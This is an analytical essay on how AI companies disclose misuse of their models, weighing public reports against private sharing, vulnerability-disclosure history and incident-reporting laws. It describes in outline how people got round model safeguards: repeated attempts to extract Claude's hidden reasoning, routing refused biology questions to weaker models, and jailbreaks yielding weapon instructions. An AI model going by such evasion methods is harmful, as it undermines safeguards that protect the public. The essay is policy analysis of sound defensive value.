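Anthropic said it withheld details to protect the users, who were working scientists. It did not claim that they intended harm, and identifying them or their laboratories could have put them at risk. This explains well why it left out institutions and countries. It explains the missing biological agents and techniques only if those would have identified a laboratory, which is possible in a small field. Fear of helping weapons developers would be the more natural explanation, but Anthropic did not offer it. Volz's *Anthropic says it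 blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* likewise reports that the company withheld names and agents partly because it was unsure what the scientists were trying to do.

This caution leaves readers unsure how worried to be. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That goes well beyond Anthropic's own account, since Klein said in the same article that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into weapons. Without knowing the country or institution involved, outsiders cannot tell which description is closer to the truth. Outside reviewers could help, and Anthropic used two, Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez, but Volz does not say whether they saw the underlying chats or only the draft. The National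 (2026) quotes an X user's complaint that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", which is a fair criticism of the biology cases.

That criticism is less fair to the hacking cases in the same report, where Anthropic named malware such as PowerChrome and DarkSword, operators' online aliases, the open-source tools they used, and some of their domains. Treating these cases differently is mostly sensible. Someone who steals a terabyte of data and demands a ransom has made their intent clear, so publishing details is less likely to harm an innocent person. Many organisations can also search their records for a malicious domain, but few can act on the name of a biological virus. At worst, a copied hack would usually do much less harm than a copied pathogen.

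Anthropic was less cautious in describing its own safeguards. In the biology section, it said which broad kinds of work its filters were built to block, which kinds they let through by design, and that a researcher had ended up using weaker models with lighter protection. Someone trying to get around the filters might find this more useful than the name of a country. A legislator would need the same information to judge whether the filters are adequate, so Anthropic could not have hidden it from adversaries without also hiding it from legislators.

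Its section on distillation went further, explaining how two Chinese AI companies had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from competitors. Anthropic added that it was still introducing defences against this method, which other companies may have first learned about from the report.

### Have adversaries learned from the reports?

Some of Anthropic's own findings look like evidence that attackers copy what it publishes. In November 2025 it described an operating model in which AI agents carry out most of an attack. In September 2026 it wrote that this model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", including state services, criminal gangs and lone hacktivists. A critic could say that Anthropic published the idea and attackers took it up within ten months.

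The timing is consistent with attackers having learned from Anthropic's report, but there are other possible explanations. Attackers could download public frameworks such as PentAGI, which organise AI agents for hacking in much the same way. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist and a Russian-speaking criminal group had both used such frameworks, which were more practical sources than a misuse report that contained no code. Anthropic does not say when the frameworks appeared, but any that were public before the report came out in November 2025 could not have been based on it.

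Models also improved during those months, so a plan that would have failed in mid-2025 might have worked in 2026. The plan is fairly obvious, since programmers were already giving long tasks to AI agents, and a hacker who used the same products at work could have thought of it independently. Because Anthropic chooses notable cases to report, any new method also looks more common than it is. Still, none of these explanations rules out the possibility that the November report persuaded some attackers that the approach was worth the effort. An attacker who needed only encouragement would leave little evidence of having read it.

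Better evidence would be an actor who quoted a misuse report, or who dropped a habit soon after a report exposed it. The hacking and biology cases contain no clear example of either. But Anthropic repeatedly documents people adapting to bans and blocks. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The developer of the platform that gave biologists covert access wrote an automated test to check that forbidden questions went to a more permissive model. Neither needed a misuse report, because both had already learned what they needed from the model's refusals.

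An offender cannot learn from a ban that an investigator noticed a mistranslated word or matched two hosting records, so a report adds most to what offenders know when it explains how a company linked accounts to each other or to an employer. Anthropic sees influence operators taking more care. They ask Claude to remove the signs of machine writing, and they strip codenames and metadata from files before delivery. They may have learned this from misuse reports, but platforms' enforcement and ordinary professional caution would have led them to do the same. Offenders also teach each other, and one influence operator was building a course on his methods.

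Other operators have kept making mistakes that companies had already publicised. The Russian operatives in OpenAI's October 2026 report used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Similar paperwork had exposed a Chinese campaign in the February report, though some of the Russian activity may predate that report. This is only weak evidence that adversaries ignore the reports, because companies mostly catch careless operators. An operator who read the February report and moved such paperwork off ChatGPT would not appear in the October one. Companies could look for adversaries who read the reports by searching their chat logs for banned users who had pasted one in.

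The evidence that attackers read other things defenders write is firmer. One criminal who stole data from software companies appeared to collect submissions from HackerOne, a service through which researchers report security flaws for a reward, to prepare attacks on particular targets. A Chinese-speaking group's automated search for new flaws included a step that looked up earlier demonstration attacks. A Chinese defence analyst was asking Claude about a microwave weapon within days of its public disclosure. The criminal and the Chinese-speaking group wanted technical material about specific targets or flaws, which most misuse reports do not contain. Publishing working code or a successful prompt would give such readers something much closer to what they already collect.

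## The case for sharing details privately first

A company that catches someone misusing its model can privately give the prompts, code and indicators to organisations that can act on them, and either publish a less detailed account at once or a full one later. Anthropic did part of this with the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. It notified victims and worked with the authorities during its investigation, and it shared indicators privately, but the process did not include releasing them to everyone else later.

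Supporters of this middle position borrow it from computer security, where researchers have argued for decades about what to do with a newly discovered software flaw.

### How software researchers settled on deadlines

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Many researchers did this in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that a software maker has little reason to spend money on a flaw its customers can't see, and that customers who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, that researchers who published instructions for exploiting flaws had armed the authors of destructive worms such as Code Red.

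Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes later, usually after a deadline. The deadline gives the maker time to write a patch but prevents it from burying the report. The CERT Coordination Center, which has received reports of flaws since 1988, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without technical details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call coordinated disclosure a hard-won compromise and stress that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

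### What happened after disclosure

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT and the website SecurityFocus to measure how long software makers took to fix flaws. Once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, which supports the argument that makers need pressure to fix flaws.

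Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems to compare attacks on flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Full disclosure mainly made attacks happen earlier, so delaying it helps only if defenders use the extra time.

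Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on decoy computers and found mixed results. On average, flaws that were public and patched attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret, or public but unpatched. When a maker patched a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks spiked and then declined, presumably because attackers could discover the flaw by studying the patch. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

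Secrecy also fails when attackers find the flaw first. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used antivirus data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that malicious files had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and advocates of openness can cite this period, when only the attackers knew about the flaws. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times, which advocates of secrecy can cite. However, that figure is a maximum from a small sample, and mass attacks on ordinary computers may each do less damage than the targeted ones that came before.

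Together these studies support a short private period over either extreme, at least for software. All four rely on data more than a decade old. None was an experiment, so the flaws that researchers chose to publish in full may have differed from the rest in ways that also attracted attackers.

### When secrecy works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy policy in the Clinton White House, offered a more general theory in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

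| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Keep it secret, as armies do with battle plans | Share it selectively with those who need it |
| **Helps attackers little** | Disclosure matters little, as with facts already in the public domain | Publish it, as open-source programmers do with code |

Prompts and attack code seem to belong in the top right, where Swire recommended selective sharing. He had in mind cases such as police sharing information about suspected terrorists, which could tip them off if it became public.

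Swire also explained why secrecy protects an army better than a computer network. A hidden trap works well against an enemy who attacks once, but badly against attackers who can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. AI models face repeated attacks, such as those by the lab that tried thousands of extraction techniques on Claude. Secrecy about how a model's safeguards work is therefore likely to lose its effect quickly, although it may still slow down an attacker who can't make thousands of attempts.

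### Misuse without a patch

The comparison with software works best for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The company can also apply the fix centrally, whereas a software maker has to wait for customers to install a patch.

Most misuse can't be fixed with a patch. The "Date Bait" scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages and write daily reports, and no patch can remove a model's ability to translate. OpenAI could ban them, but the same method would work on another company's model or on an open-weight model, which nobody can update once people have downloaded it. Disclosure deadlines in software are meant to give customers a patch before attackers get the details, but for a romance scam there may never be a date after which publication is safe.

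Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made an early version of this argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which considers whether researchers should publish AI work that others could misuse. They warned against assuming that the answer from computer security also holds for AI. They argued that publication favours defence if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it, and if defenders can find a solution and spread it easily. Software flaws often meet the conditions on the defenders' side, but AI research may not, because many of the harms exploit people and institutions, which change more slowly than code. The paper is theoretical and predates both ChatGPT and the first misuse reports. Its conditions still apply to those reports, although a misuse report, unlike new research, describes something that at least one attacker already knows how to do.

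Sharing details privately before publishing them can be useful even without a patch. Banks can freeze accounts, platforms can remove advertisements and other AI companies can search their logs before the offender learns that anyone is looking. A sensible deadline for publication would therefore depend on how long these steps take. It could be days for a list of domains and much longer for a prompt that still works on other companies' models.

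A harder problem is enforcing the deadline. In software, an outsider usually finds the flaw and can publish it if the maker stalls. With AI misuse, the AI company finds the case, holds the evidence and decides when to publish, so no outsider can publish the details if the company delays.

### Who gets the private version

Some of the best evidence that sharing leads to action comes from private tips. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan influence operation, and one from WhatsApp started OpenAI's July 2026 scam investigation. Both cases ended in bans, a result no one has shown for most published reports. But we know about these tips only because the companies chose to mention them, and tips that led to no action would not appear in any report.

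The main formal channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it.

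In 2023, companies had already promised the White House that they would share information with governments and each other, including about attempts to get round safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on all eight of their commitments and gave them an average of 53%. The score covers only what companies had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024, so it could miss private sharing. The paper's main criticism of the commitments is that nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

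Outsiders who want to warn an AI company about a flaw often have no way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Companies most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

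In the United States, private sharing also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical information about cyber threats with each other or the government under its rules. Congress has let the law lapse twice, and it is next due to expire on 11 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026)). A long-term renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

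Even if Congress renews the law, it will cover only part of what misuse reports contain. Congress wrote it for evidence of hacking, such as malicious addresses and methods of defeating security controls. A list of fake journalists or a romance scammer's script would probably fall outside it, so companies would have to use their ordinary legal judgement before sharing one.

### What the law requires

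Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on reporting incidents that involve the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's rules are in the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies comply with the Act. The table compares the laws of California and New York with the European rules. California's terms come from the text of its law, SB 53, on the legal site CounselStack, and New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

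| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start of duty** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| **What companies report** | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control of it; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The same | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law |
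| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **How fast** | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the Code, depending on the harm |
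| **What stays confidential** | Reports are exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The same exemption; annual summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information; companies need not publish incident reports |
| **Ordinary fraud or propaganda** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it causes one of the listed harms |

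New York's 72-hour deadline is also stricter because it starts when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, while California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers one. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this earlier start as a late win for legislators over the governor, who had proposed California's version.

The American laws would have covered almost none of the cases in the misuse reports. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". On the public evidence, the 2025 espionage campaign meets neither condition, because people chose the targets and reviewed Claude's work, and nobody has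 reported damage on that scale. Anthropic's five biology cases would not count either, because expert help with a weapon becomes reportable only once the harm has happened. The definition does not include propaganda.

The European rules set a much lower threshold, since one death can be enough. A scam that drove a victim to suicide, or an attack that shut down a hospital, could qualify if the company learned that its model was involved. But an AI company rarely learns what happens to victims, as OpenAI's uncertainty about "Date Bait" showed. The Code's deadlines also apply only to companies that signed it, which Meta declined to do.

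These laws therefore create a private channel for reporting disasters and let companies decide whether to report nearly all everyday misuse. The public will not learn much from it. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the California legislators and governor who receive incident reports may get them with trade secrets removed. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and could be almost empty, which might mean either that nothing terrible happened or that the threshold for reporting was very high.

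### Proposals for a shared body

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal version of the state laws. Companies would report critical incidents to a government agency within 15 days, the agency would share the reports with other federal agencies and national laboratories, and the reports would be exempt from public records law. The definition of an incident is close to California's, so the proposal would not cover ordinary misuse. Anthropic wants a separate channel between developers for only one kind of misuse, distillation, which is also the kind that most directly hurts its business.

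The same framework includes a better approach for public documents such as risk reports. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a judgement on whether the redactions were appropriate. This would also suit misuse reports, especially the biology cases.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each report by a common standard, warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. It would also publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them. American university researchers took a first step in July 2026 when they released FLARE-AI, a tool for sending reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. A clearinghouse would again allow an outsider to enforce a deadline, but only for jailbreaks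 that outsiders find. To cover misuse, it would depend on companies handing over cases from their own logs.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* proposes an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", which governments would set up to combine evidence from AI companies, cloud platforms and others. Its model is the Global Signal Exchange, where companies pool signs of online scams. The new exchange would help against attackers who split their work between several providers. But it would also put a lot of sensitive information about users in one place, including users a company has wrongly suspected, and the proposal does not discuss how to protect them.

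### Insiders and outsiders

Private sharing favours organisations that already have connections. A large bank or a cloud company can sign an agreement with Anthropic, but a small charity, a local newspaper or a ministry in a poor country probably can't. Such organisations are common targets of the surveillance and propaganda in the reports. The developers of open-weight models may be left out as well. The US biosecurity board had the same difficulty with the bird flu papers.

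Confidentiality also often lasts longer than the danger that justified it. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's programme has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They have a stake in this, since both find jailbreaks, but their comparison with Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks supports their case. That programme requires no confidentiality agreement and lets people publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. If this is safe for hacking, companies need a better justification for permanently banning discussion of fixed flaws in other areas.

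Private channels can also leak. Microsoft runs a programme that warns security firms about flaws in advance. In 2012, after attack code for a Windows flaw leaked, it concluded that one member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it. If a company shares details with more organisations to be fair to outsiders, a leak becomes more likely.

Supporters of private sharing can reply that a small organisation rarely has staff who could use a list of malicious domains, and relies for protection on the firms that run its email and security software. If those firms receive the list, their customers benefit without seeing it. This argument is good for hacking but much weaker for propaganda and surveillance, where the people who most need a warning are readers, journalists and dissidents, and no supplier can act on it for them. It also doesn't address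 the loss of public scrutiny when details are kept private.

A fixed publication date would answer more of the objection. A company could say at the outset that it has given indicators to certain kinds of organisation and will publish them after, say, 90 days unless it explains why not. Outsiders would still get the indicators late, but they could eventually check the company's account and search their own records. The companies have shown that they can share privately and that they can publish, but they have not yet committed to publishing what they share on a schedule that others could hold them to.
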